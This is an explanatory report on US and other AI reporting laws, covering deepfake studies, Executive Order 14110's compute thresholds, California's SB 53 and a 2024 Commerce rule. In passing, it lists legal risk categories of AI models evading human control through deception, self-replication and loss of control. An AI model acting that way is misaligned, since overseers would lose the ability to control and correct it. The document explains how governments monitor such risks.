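# What AI reporting laws cover: synthetic content, frontier models or computing power

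## What a government can ask to be told about AI

AI reporting laws require companies, or sometimes government agencies, to give a public body specified information about artificial intelligence. The laws differ most in what they cover. Some cover synthetic content, which is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. Others cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, or the chips and data centres that developers need to build them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier model laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois. The European Union, South Korea, China and India have their own rules.

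Governments want this information because they have little of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, found that policymakers and the public have limited information about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most advanced models. They know least about systems companies use only in-house. The experts accept that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

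### From chips to content

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can monitor computing hardware more easily than the other ingredients of AI. AI chips, the processors that do the arithmetic, are physical objects that officials can identify, count and track, and a small number of firms dominate the key steps in making them. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to monitor because they are easy to copy and share. From sales records, an official could learn how many chips a company holds, of what type, and perhaps where they are, but not what they are doing. The same chips can train a new model or serve the users of an existing one, and according to the paper, serving users already took up most AI computing.

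The company then connects its chips through a fast network into a computing cluster, so that thousands of them can work on one job. A big cluster is hard to hide because it fills a large data centre and uses a lot of electricity. Officials could ask for its location, owner and capacity. Most AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate outside China. A government can therefore question the cloud company as well as the developer.

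The training run comes next. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Staff then refine the model for particular uses, which takes less computing and a lot of human labour. This is the first stage at which an official could learn about a particular model, including that a run is under way, how big it is and how the company protects the work from theft. Hardly anybody outside the company would otherwise know. Before the US government began to require notice in 2023, it typically learned of new advanced models only after their developers had announced them, according to Sastry and colleagues.

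Training produces a model, in practice a very large file of weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the file can run the model. At this stage, an official could ask for test results, for instance on whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and how the company protects the file. The official could also ask how the company uses the model, since developers increasingly use their strongest models for their own research, sometimes before any release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose, among other things, what tasks these models do, how long they run without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

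A model needs a product around it to reach customers. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a service that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The operator of a service could tell officials who uses it, what its safeguards block and what has gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events after release, on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. The operator and the developer may be different firms. If one firm's customer-service bot runs on another firm's model, each firm sees only part of what happens.

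The last thing a government can ask about is the content AI produces. A user types a request, receives an essay or a video clip, and may send it anywhere. An official could learn what sort of material circulates, whom it harms and how well detection tools work, but could learn little of this from the developer alone. Once a clip is on a social network, its maker may be unknown. Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them on a private machine, so there may be no company with records of what those models produce.

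### Reporting, publishing, labelling, registering

A law can impose any of four duties along this chain, and it is easy to run them together.

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a government body, periodically or after an event. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's 2025 law on frontier models, imposes both kinds. Each quarter, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model materially contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which are listed events such as theft of model weights or loss of control. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Charnock and colleagues.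 Under the statute's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was related to internal use.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework on their websites that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a detailed public account of internal safeguards could help somebody get round them, and that news of a company shifting its computing towards in-house research might push its rivals to do the same. They therefore favour short public summaries, with the sensitive detail going to regulators and trusted evaluators.

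Sastry and colleagues warn that an agency that collects confidential reports may become a prime target for espionage because it holds commercially valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider had access to its models. But they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because the published framework leaves a written record that others can hold against them later. That argument is less convincing for the quarterly summaries, which only the regulator sees.

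A labelling duty requires somebody to mark content as AI-generated, either visibly or in machine-readable form. The label is meant for the audience, and an official learns from it only what any other viewer does. Even if every synthetic image in a country were labelled, its regulator would know nothing more about the companies behind them.

Registration puts a person, company or product on an official list before it may operate. *AI Model Registries* (2024) distinguishes this from licensing, in which the government decides who may engage in an activity and can take a product off the market if it fails to meet the terms. The paper favours a registry for now because safety testing and incident reporting are still immature, so licences would enforce standards whose effects are poorly understood. A registry works much like a licence, however, if the agency may refuse an entry. Registries can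 also cover things other than models. AB 1405, a Californian law, creates one for AI auditors, starting in 2029, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

AI reporting laws also differ in who must report. In the examples so far, a company reports to an agency. Under other laws, an agency reports to the legislature, and companies may have no part in it. SB 53 requires both. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must report to the Legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Where a law requires only the agency to report, "mandatory AI reporting" can mean that civil servants write a study from whatever they can find, with no power to make a company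 answer.

### How to count computation

A law on frontier models needs a measurable threshold above which the reporting duty applies. Legislators have often based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers.

For most language models a simple formula comes close:

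training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, chiefly its weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text, and text that the model goes through twice counts twice. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, as the research group Epoch AI explains in its guide *Estimation*. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the formula the common approximation, and the European Commission (2025) offers it to companies in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

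Let the company's chatbot have a trillion parameters (10^12) and train on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13). Then

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

or a one followed by 26 zeros. The United States chose this figure for its first reporting threshold, in 2023. The first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above it was xAI's Grok-3, of February 2025.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. Many models instead have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters on each token, and Epoch AI counts only the active parameters for these models. If our trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, its training compute would be about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of what its total parameter count would suggest.

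FLOP is a total, like the distance a car has driven. The capacity of a chip or a cluster is a rate, like the car's speed, and engineers give it in operations per second (FLOP/s). The abbreviations look almost the same, and it is worth checking which one a law has in mind. The two are connected by a second formula in the European Commission's guidelines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

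Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI estimates that it is around 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

If the company rents 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second, the cluster's peak is about 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. With half the chips, it would take about 117 days to reach the same total. An official who knows a cluster's capacity can therefore work out what someone could train on it and how quickly, but still has to ask whether anyone has done that training.

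The total depends partly on convention. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if the developer of one of the largest models generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used for all 100. The total excludes failed experiments and safety tests. The developer may use either formula if its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

Outsiders' estimates are far less accurate. Epoch AI had to base its estimate of GPT-4's training compute on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and it classes the result as speculative, meaning the true figure could be about 31 times higher or lower. Sastry and colleagues call computing power easy to measure, report and verify, which is fair for someone with the company's logs but much less so for anyone else. That is a decent argument for making the company report the number. There is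 a separate dispute about whether the number is a good guide to danger.

### Orders, rules and statutes

A reporting duty lasts only as long as the legal instrument behind it, and in the United States there are three main ones.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service introduction, that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders. An order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A president who wants reports from private companies therefore looks for an existing statute, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose powers include collecting information from industry for national defence. A president can issue an order quickly, but a later president can generally revoke it just as quickly,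 and Congress can nullify the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power.

An agency rule is a regulation that a department writes under authority from a statute. The agency ordinarily has to publish a draft, which is not binding, and take public comments before it issues the final rule. To change or repeal that rule, it ordinarily has to repeat these steps. In 2018 President Trump issued Executive Order 13843, which purported to amend three provisions of the federal regulations directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* relays the Congressional Research Service's tentative view that the order itself might be exempt from the procedure, but that an agency changing its regulations to carry out the order would still need to give notice and take comments. A final rule can therefore stay in force, at least for a while, after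 a new president revokes the order that prompted it. If the rule is still a draft when the order is revoked, the agency can let it lapse.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, so it is the hardest of the three to undo. It is also the slowest to make. In California, Moses notes, new laws usually take effect the following January, and a bill that is to take effect sooner generally needs a two-thirds vote or a special legislative vehicle. When Governor Gavin Newsom wanted to move faster in September 2026, he issued an executive order directing state agencies to speed up implementation of the audit laws and to draft recommendations on, among other things, wider incident reporting. State statutes are also vulnerable to preemption, in which Congress displaces them with a federal law on the same matter.

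## How US deepfake laws made agencies report on synthetic content

The first AI reporting laws in the United States covered deepfakes, and they applied to government agencies rather than companies. Between December 2019 and January 2021, Congress enacted three laws that required officials to study realistic AI forgeries and report their findings to Congress.

The longest-running of these duties began as S. 2065, a bill that Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced in July 2019 with cosponsors from both parties. The version the Senate passed that October, the *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (U.S. Congress, 2019), would have required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report on deepfake technology within a year, and then annually for five years. A House version would have required a first report after 200 days and another every 18 months.

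### Why Congress wanted to know

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2019) explained in Senate Report 116-93, also titled *Deepfake Report Act of 2019*, that it wanted a yearly account of how far people were using deepfakes to weaken national security, undermine elections and manipulate media. It was most worried about China and Russia. The committee relied on testimony from Clint Watts, a researcher on foreign influence, who expected both countries to use fakes to discredit dissidents and distort what Americans believe. Watts also warned that a fake could set off violence in the short term, and pointed to false rumours that had spread on WhatsApp in India.

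Much of the committee's evidence came from campaigns that had not needed deepfakes. It cited Facebook's estimate that Russian-backed bots had put fabricated content before about half of 250 million eligible voters between January 2015 and August 2017. The committee argued that adversaries who had done so much with crude tools would do more with better ones. That was plausible but still a forecast in 2019, which was a fair reason to order a study before writing rules. In a statement that appears in Defense One's *Deepfake Threats Would Get Annual DHS Look Under Proposed Law*, Portman similarly said that Congress would face hard questions about privacy and civil liberties and first needed a sound understanding of the technology. In April 2023, the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* still described the security problems as ones that could arise in the coming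 years.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 through 2024, and the committee noted that the bill imposed no mandate on the private sector.

### Three laws in just over a year

Another proposal became law before Portman's when President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, the annual defence policy law, on 20 December 2019. WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019) describes the act's deepfake provisions as the nation's first federal law on the subject. Section 5709 gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days, until mid-June 2020, to report to the congressional intelligence committees on foreign governments' use of deepfakes. The report had to assess Chinese and Russian capabilities and name the bodies in both countries that supported the work. It also had to explain how quickly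 and confidently American agencies could recognise machine-made media, and whether they needed more money or legal powers. A separate section authorised up to $5 million in prizes for detection tools.

Section 5709 contains a second duty, which works more like incident reporting. The director must notify the committees each time there is credible information that a foreign entity has aimed, or will aim, deepfakes or machine-written text at American elections or domestic politics. A notice is due only if the director can also attribute the campaign to a foreign government, an affiliate or an individual, because the U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* joins the two conditions with "and". WilmerHale's summary instead treats attribution as a separate trigger. The attribution requirement leaves a sizeable gap, because competent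 forgers hide the source and the director need not report a campaign that nobody can trace.

Portman's bill, meanwhile, had stalled in a House subcommittee. Defense One reported that in mid-2020 Portman and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, offered it as an amendment to the next defence bill. It became section 9004 of the fiscal 2021 act, which Congress enacted over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004* (2021), reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA, makes the head of science and technology at DHS responsible for the reports.

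The lawyer Matthew Ferraro pointed out in The Hill's *Congress's deepening interest in deepfakes* that the intelligence report covered only foreign states and their proxies, whereas DHS had to look at fraud, civil rights violations and harm to vulnerable people, whoever was responsible. Ferraro took the civil rights language as an apparent reference to deepfake pornography. The department also had to describe ways to detect forgeries and warn users about them.

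DHS has few ways to get this information. Section 9004 lets it consult other agencies and hold public hearings. The section also exempts DHS from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally requires an agency to get White House clearance before asking ten or more people the same questions. DHS can therefore send out a questionnaire more easily than most agencies can, but the section does not require companies to answer.

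The third law was the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act*, or IOGAN Act, which Trump signed on 23 December 2020. A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks that improve by training against each other, one producing fakes and the other trying to spot them. The act directs the National Science Foundation to fund research on manipulated content, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support research towards measurements and standards. The directors of both agencies also had to send Congress one joint report on whether they could work with companies on detection. Congress wrote in its findings that other techniques would probably produce convincing deepfakes too, and the act also covers those techniques.

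| Law | Who reports | First report due | Later duties | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 defence act, section 5709 | Director of National Intelligence | Mid-June 2020 | Annual updates, repealed in December 2022; notices of foreign election deepfakes, still in force | Foreign use of deepfakes |
| IOGAN Act, section 5 | National Science Foundation and NIST | 23 December 2021 | None | Detection research with companies |
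| Fiscal 2021 defence act, section 9004 | Department of Homeland Security | 1 January 2022 | Annual reports for five years | Forgeries by anyone, foreign or domestic |

The fiscal 2021 act also ordered a narrower study. Section 589F required the Secretary of Defense to assess the threat from foreign actors who fake media of service members and their families, according to AGORA's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*. Ferraro's article reports that a scammer had recently used deepfakes of an admiral to take almost $300,000 from a widow in California.

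### What counts as a forgery

Section 9004 took its definition of digital content forgery from the Senate bill. The term means "the use of emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence and machine learning techniques ...".

A cloned voice used to ask a father for bail money plainly qualifies, and so does machine-written text if its author means to deceive. Ferraro told the news site Nextgov, in an interview that Defense One carried, that people often overlook the danger of such text. Someone could use it to manipulate social media conversations or to flood public comment periods on agencies' draft rules.

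The intent test leaves out obvious satire and special effects in films. It also seems to leave out honest errors, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, which may mislead readers even though nobody intended it to. Fake nude images are harder to classify, because a boy who makes one of a classmate and shares it openly as a fake humiliates her without trying to deceive anyone. Section 9004 lists harassment among the uses that DHS must describe, but on a strict reading this covers only forgeries, which must be made with intent to mislead.

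The words "emerging technologies" also narrow the definition. An altered video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, sound drunk was among the episodes that alarmed the Senate committee. It would probably fall outside the committee's own definition because its maker had used ordinary editing software.

Intent is also hard to establish from the outside. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (March 2026) described an advertisement by the National Republican Senatorial Committee in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, appears to speak to the camera, though he never filmed it. Whether the clip is a forgery under section 9004 depends on what the committee wanted voters to believe, which no detection tool can measure. Courts regularly judge intent, and Texas put a similar test into a criminal law on election deepfakes in 2019, but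 a platform that handles millions of uploads a day could hardly judge the intent behind each one.

The definition's vagueness does little harm in a government study. DHS may add any information the secretary thinks appropriate, and it must assess both the benefits and the dangers of using deep learning to depict events that never happened. The definition would work much less well in a law that required companies to count or report forgeries. Section 5709 avoids the problem by defining machine-generated text only by how it is made and limiting the inquiry to foreign actors.

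### What the agencies delivered

The reports are harder to find than the laws that required them. The intelligence director's report had to be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, but the law did not require the director to publish it. Rob Miller, a member of the public, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The director's office told Miller that about 575 cases were ahead in the queue and later estimated a wait of 120 to 180 days. Its answer was due in January 2023, but the request was still open in September 2025. Congress may well have received the report on time. In December 2022, Congress repealed the requirement for annual updates but kept the one for election notices.

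Homeland Security's best-documented report is *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*, a 99-page study that it announced on 10 January 2025. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries* describes the study's subject as the technologies used to create and spread digital content forgeries, and how foreign governments and non-governmental groups could use them. This description closely matches the wording of section 9004. Press coverage did not link the study to that section, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

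The study's main case was a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter on 22 May 2023. Law Street Media's *Questioning U.S. Readiness for Deepfake Attacks* reports that the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge shared it and the stock market dipped. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated but took no action, and nobody identified the culprit. Even if the image had been aimed at an election, section 5709 would not have required anyone to notify Congress.

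The DHS paper concluded that officials across the government still needed to define who would do what if a foreign adversary launched such an attack in real time. Law Street Media took this to mean that there was no plan. That goes a little further than the paper did, but its advice suggests that the government wasn't ready. The paper came four years after Congress ordered the annual reports.

The study described a role for staff training and automated tools that analyse context in countering deepfakes, and called for other methods of stopping their spread. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been similarly cautious about detection in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2024). False stories can keep spreading after someone has exposed the deepfake behind them, and forgers keep finding ways to evade detectors.

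These findings are useful, but they are mostly about the government's own preparedness and about technology that outsiders can examine. The department had no power to question developers, so it could not be expected to say much about what they were building.

It is unclear from the public record whether DHS met its deadlines, because section 9004 requires the department to send its reports to Congress but does not require it to publish them. The January 2025 study was nine days late if it was that year's report, and three years late if it was the first.

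It is also unclear when the duty ends. The law requires a report within one year "and annually thereafter for 5 years", which literally means six reports, the last due on 1 January 2027. The Congressional Budget Office counted five when it estimated the cost of the Senate bill, which had the same wording. That would make the last one due on 1 January 2026. As of December 2026, the duty has therefore either lapsed or has one report left. No renewal seems to be under way. *Federal Legislation*, a list of deepfake bills that the University of Maryland, Baltimore County updated in April 2026, contains no proposal to extend the duty, although the list is not exhaustive. Ferraro, who advised the Secretary of Homeland Security from 2023 to 2025, did not mention the reports when testifying to the Senate about deepfake fraud in July 2026.

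The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is still working on deepfakes. In September 2026 it extended its tests of remote identity checks to cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. These tests evaluate commercial technology and are separate from reporting to Congress.

### From studies to duties on companies

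A 2021 bill in the U.S. Congress proposed a task force on provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and how people have altered it. The task force would have examined whether standards for such records were feasible and suggested policy changes. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also directed agencies to work on synthetic content, and NIST surveyed methods of labelling it and tracing its origin.

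The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, was the first federal law to give platforms a duty to act on deepfakes. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI forgeries. Platforms must give victims a way to report such images and must remove reported images within 48 hours. The act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up this process. According to UMBC's summary, the criminal offence depends on whether the publisher intended or caused harm, so a boy who openly shares a fake nude can't defend himself by saying he deceived nobody.

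The reports described in the act go from a victim to a company, which then has to delete the image. The company does not have to tell an agency how many requests it received, which tools produced the images or how often it missed the deletion deadline. An agency might demand such records, but it would have to open an investigation first.

Senators introduced the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media (COPIED) Act in April 2025 to create a national framework for the authenticity and traceability of digital media. The Act deals with provenance information, which is usually metadata attached to a file so that a viewer or another platform can check it. Providing this information is closer to a labelling duty than to a reporting duty, since it goes to whoever receives the file.

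UMBC still listed the COPIED Act as pending in April 2026. In July, Ferraro (2026) told senators in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* that no national law specifically covered deepfake scams and that regulators were relying on general ones, such as a Federal Trade Commission rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies. If Congress does not pass the COPIED Act before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

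Members of Congress have also continued to propose agency reports. The AI PLAN Act, introduced in the House in September 2025, would require the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce secretaries to report jointly on their strategies against AI-enabled financial crime, deepfakes and foreign election interference. Another 2025 bill would create a task force to report on how banks prevent fraud that uses AI.

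## Executive Order 14110 and mandatory reports on models and clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required reports on AI from companies as well as federal agencies. Developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters had to report to the Department of Commerce. On synthetic content, the order only directed officials to write a report and guidance, much as the deepfake laws had done. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when the Commerce rule that would have required companies to report regularly was still a draft.

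Most of the order consisted of instructions to officials. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, counted 136 deliverables in it in his testimony at a March 2024 hearing (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Section 4.2 was the exception that applied to private companies, and it caused most of the argument over the order.

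### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, state who owned and held the model weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights against attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

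NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers:

- whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and write code that exploits them
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
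- whether it can replicate or spread itself.

Section 4.2 did not require anybody to run a test, so a company that had not tested for one of these dangers had nothing to report on it. Critics sometimes overstated what the order required. At the March hearing, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told members of Congress that developers would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government. The order told agencies to build their own testing tools, but it contained no such requirement for companies.

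The order also did not say what would happen after a bad result. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall (2023) in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that this was "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block the model's release or even order the company to delete it. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, had said on television that her department would judge whether companies' precautions were enough and hold them accountable. But section 4.2 only let her collect information, so she would have needed other authority to stop a release.

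The duty on clusters was simpler and covered more people. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The owner did not have to say what the cluster was for. (Section 4.2(c) dealt separately with foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services.)

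### Which models and clusters counted

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from the data itself rather than from labels that people have added), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

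The order gives three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities. This makes sense for a duty that is partly about the theft of weights, since a thief can try to remove the safeguards.

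The fifth condition is the one that matters most, and it is hard to apply. A company that is planning a training run does not yet know what the model will be able to do, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to define the models that were dangerous enough to qualify. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, three interim thresholds applied:

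- more than 10^26 operations of training compute, for models in general
- more than 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA and proteins
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for clusters housed in a single data centre and joined by a network of over 100 gigabits per second.

Integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) counted toward the threshold just as floating-point operations did, so a developer could not avoid it by switching number formats.

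The interim thresholds did not match the definition well, because the reports concerned dual-use foundation models but the thresholds covered "any model" above a certain amount of compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* suggests that the drafters probably assumed that any model above either threshold would meet the definition. That assumption is reasonable at 10^26 operations, but much less convincing at the 10^23 threshold for biology. A model with 5 billion parameters would pass that threshold after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens, but would have too few parameters to meet the definition. A model trained almost entirely on protein sequences would also be an odd example of training on "broad data".

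The biological threshold was low enough to apply well beyond the big AI companies. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about three times the biological threshold but only about 1/318 of the general one. A laboratory with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent utilisation could reach 10^23 operations in about three days.

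### Where 10^26 came from

Scharre, who attended a White House briefing on the order, told Henshall that an official there had said the administration set the 10^26 threshold to miss existing models but probably catch the next state-of-the-art ones. This account is second-hand, but compute estimates support it. Epoch AI put GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time, at about a fifth of the threshold. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, used a similar figure, which it described as a rumour, and called the threshold arbitrary.

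Henshall, again citing Epoch AI, reported that training compute had been doubling about every six months for a decade. At that rate a fivefold increase takes about 14 months, so counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the first model above the threshold would have appeared in about May 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the first was Grok-3 in February 2025, nine months later than the trend implied and a few weeks after Trump had revoked the order. The duty also covered planned training, so a company could have had to report a model well before releasing it. Even so, for most of the time the order was in force, practically every model on the market was below the threshold.

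Critics called the number a poor guide to danger, while supporters mostly defended it as the best measure available and one that officials could adjust later. The unit was wrong in some public discussion. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the speed of the clusters the order covered.

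### How the model and cluster thresholds fit together

A cluster exactly at the threshold can perform 10^20 operations per second at its theoretical peak. The time it needs to train a model to the general threshold is therefore

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds

or about 11.6 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same job takes about 29 days. So the cluster threshold identified, roughly, anybody who could train a reportable model within a month.

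Each duty applied to some cases that the other missed. The cluster of 50,000 H100 chips in the earlier example has only about half the threshold capacity, but it could train a 10^26-operation model in about 58 days. Its owner might not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would have had to report the model. A company that used a much larger cluster only to answer users' requests would have had to report just the cluster, and officials would at least have known whom to ask if the company changed its plans.

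The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on which peak rate is used for each chip. Morrison Foerster estimated about 50,000 H100s, using a peak rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second. That is Nvidia's figure with "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic when a set share of the numbers are zeros. Without sparsity, the peak rate is 989 trillion and the threshold is about 101,000 chips. The order did not specify which rate to use, so it was unclear whether a company with 60,000 H100s had to report.

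The network condition distinguishes a cluster from unrelated machines in the same building. The order required the machines to be "transitively connected", which means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links connects them, even if no cable joins them directly.

### A report and guidance on synthetic content

Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content and imposed no duty on companies. The order defined synthetic content as information that algorithms have generated or significantly modified. This definition did not depend on intent, so it was much wider than that of "digital content forgery", on which the Department of Homeland Security has to report.

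The section called for three documents in sequence. The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days, until late June 2024, to report to the White House on ways to authenticate content and trace its origin, label and detect synthetic content, and stop AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Within another 180 days, Commerce was to develop guidance on the existing tools. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content.

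NIST released a draft of the first document in April 2024 and the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), that November. It surveys watermarks (signals embedded in the content), metadata that records a file's history, and software meant to recognise synthetic material. According to the report, the value of each technique depends on where and how people use it. The report is a technical reference, and no company had to follow it or tell the government whether it did.

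The last step in section 4.5 was labelling guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. This was the part that would have changed what the public saw, by putting labels on official government media. If the agencies had used all the time they had, the office would have issued the guidance in about June 2025. Trump revoked the order, and with it the guidance's legal basis, five months before that.

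Biden might have found it hard to impose a similar duty on private companies. Section 4.2 relies on national defence powers, which are easier to connect to a model that could help with a cyberattack than to labelling ordinary pictures. The administration relied on voluntary promises instead. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the March hearing that the leading AI companies had made commitments to the White House in July 2023, and called their joint work on watermarking the most notable advance so far.

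### The rule Commerce proposed in 2024

The order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" but set no schedule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls and surveys of defence industries, proposed one on 11 September 2024 in a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

The proposed rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. It covered the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not a Chinese company training a model in China. The bureau defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres.

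A covered person would have had to notify the bureau by email each quarter of any training run of more than 10^26 operations and of the acquisition, development or possession of any cluster above the threshold. Each notice had to include activity planned for the next six months, so one due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. This would have given officials some warning of a large run, which a law that applied only when a model was released could not do.

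After receiving a quarterly notice, the bureau would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer all of them. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

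The questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2(a), which are training activities, ownership and protection of the weights, and red-team results. The bureau added any other information on the safety and reliability of these models, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns. Its notice lists this addition among the order's requirements, but the order contains no such item. The addition would have let the bureau ask about almost anything connected with safety.

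| Condition | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
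| Cluster location | One data centre | No condition |

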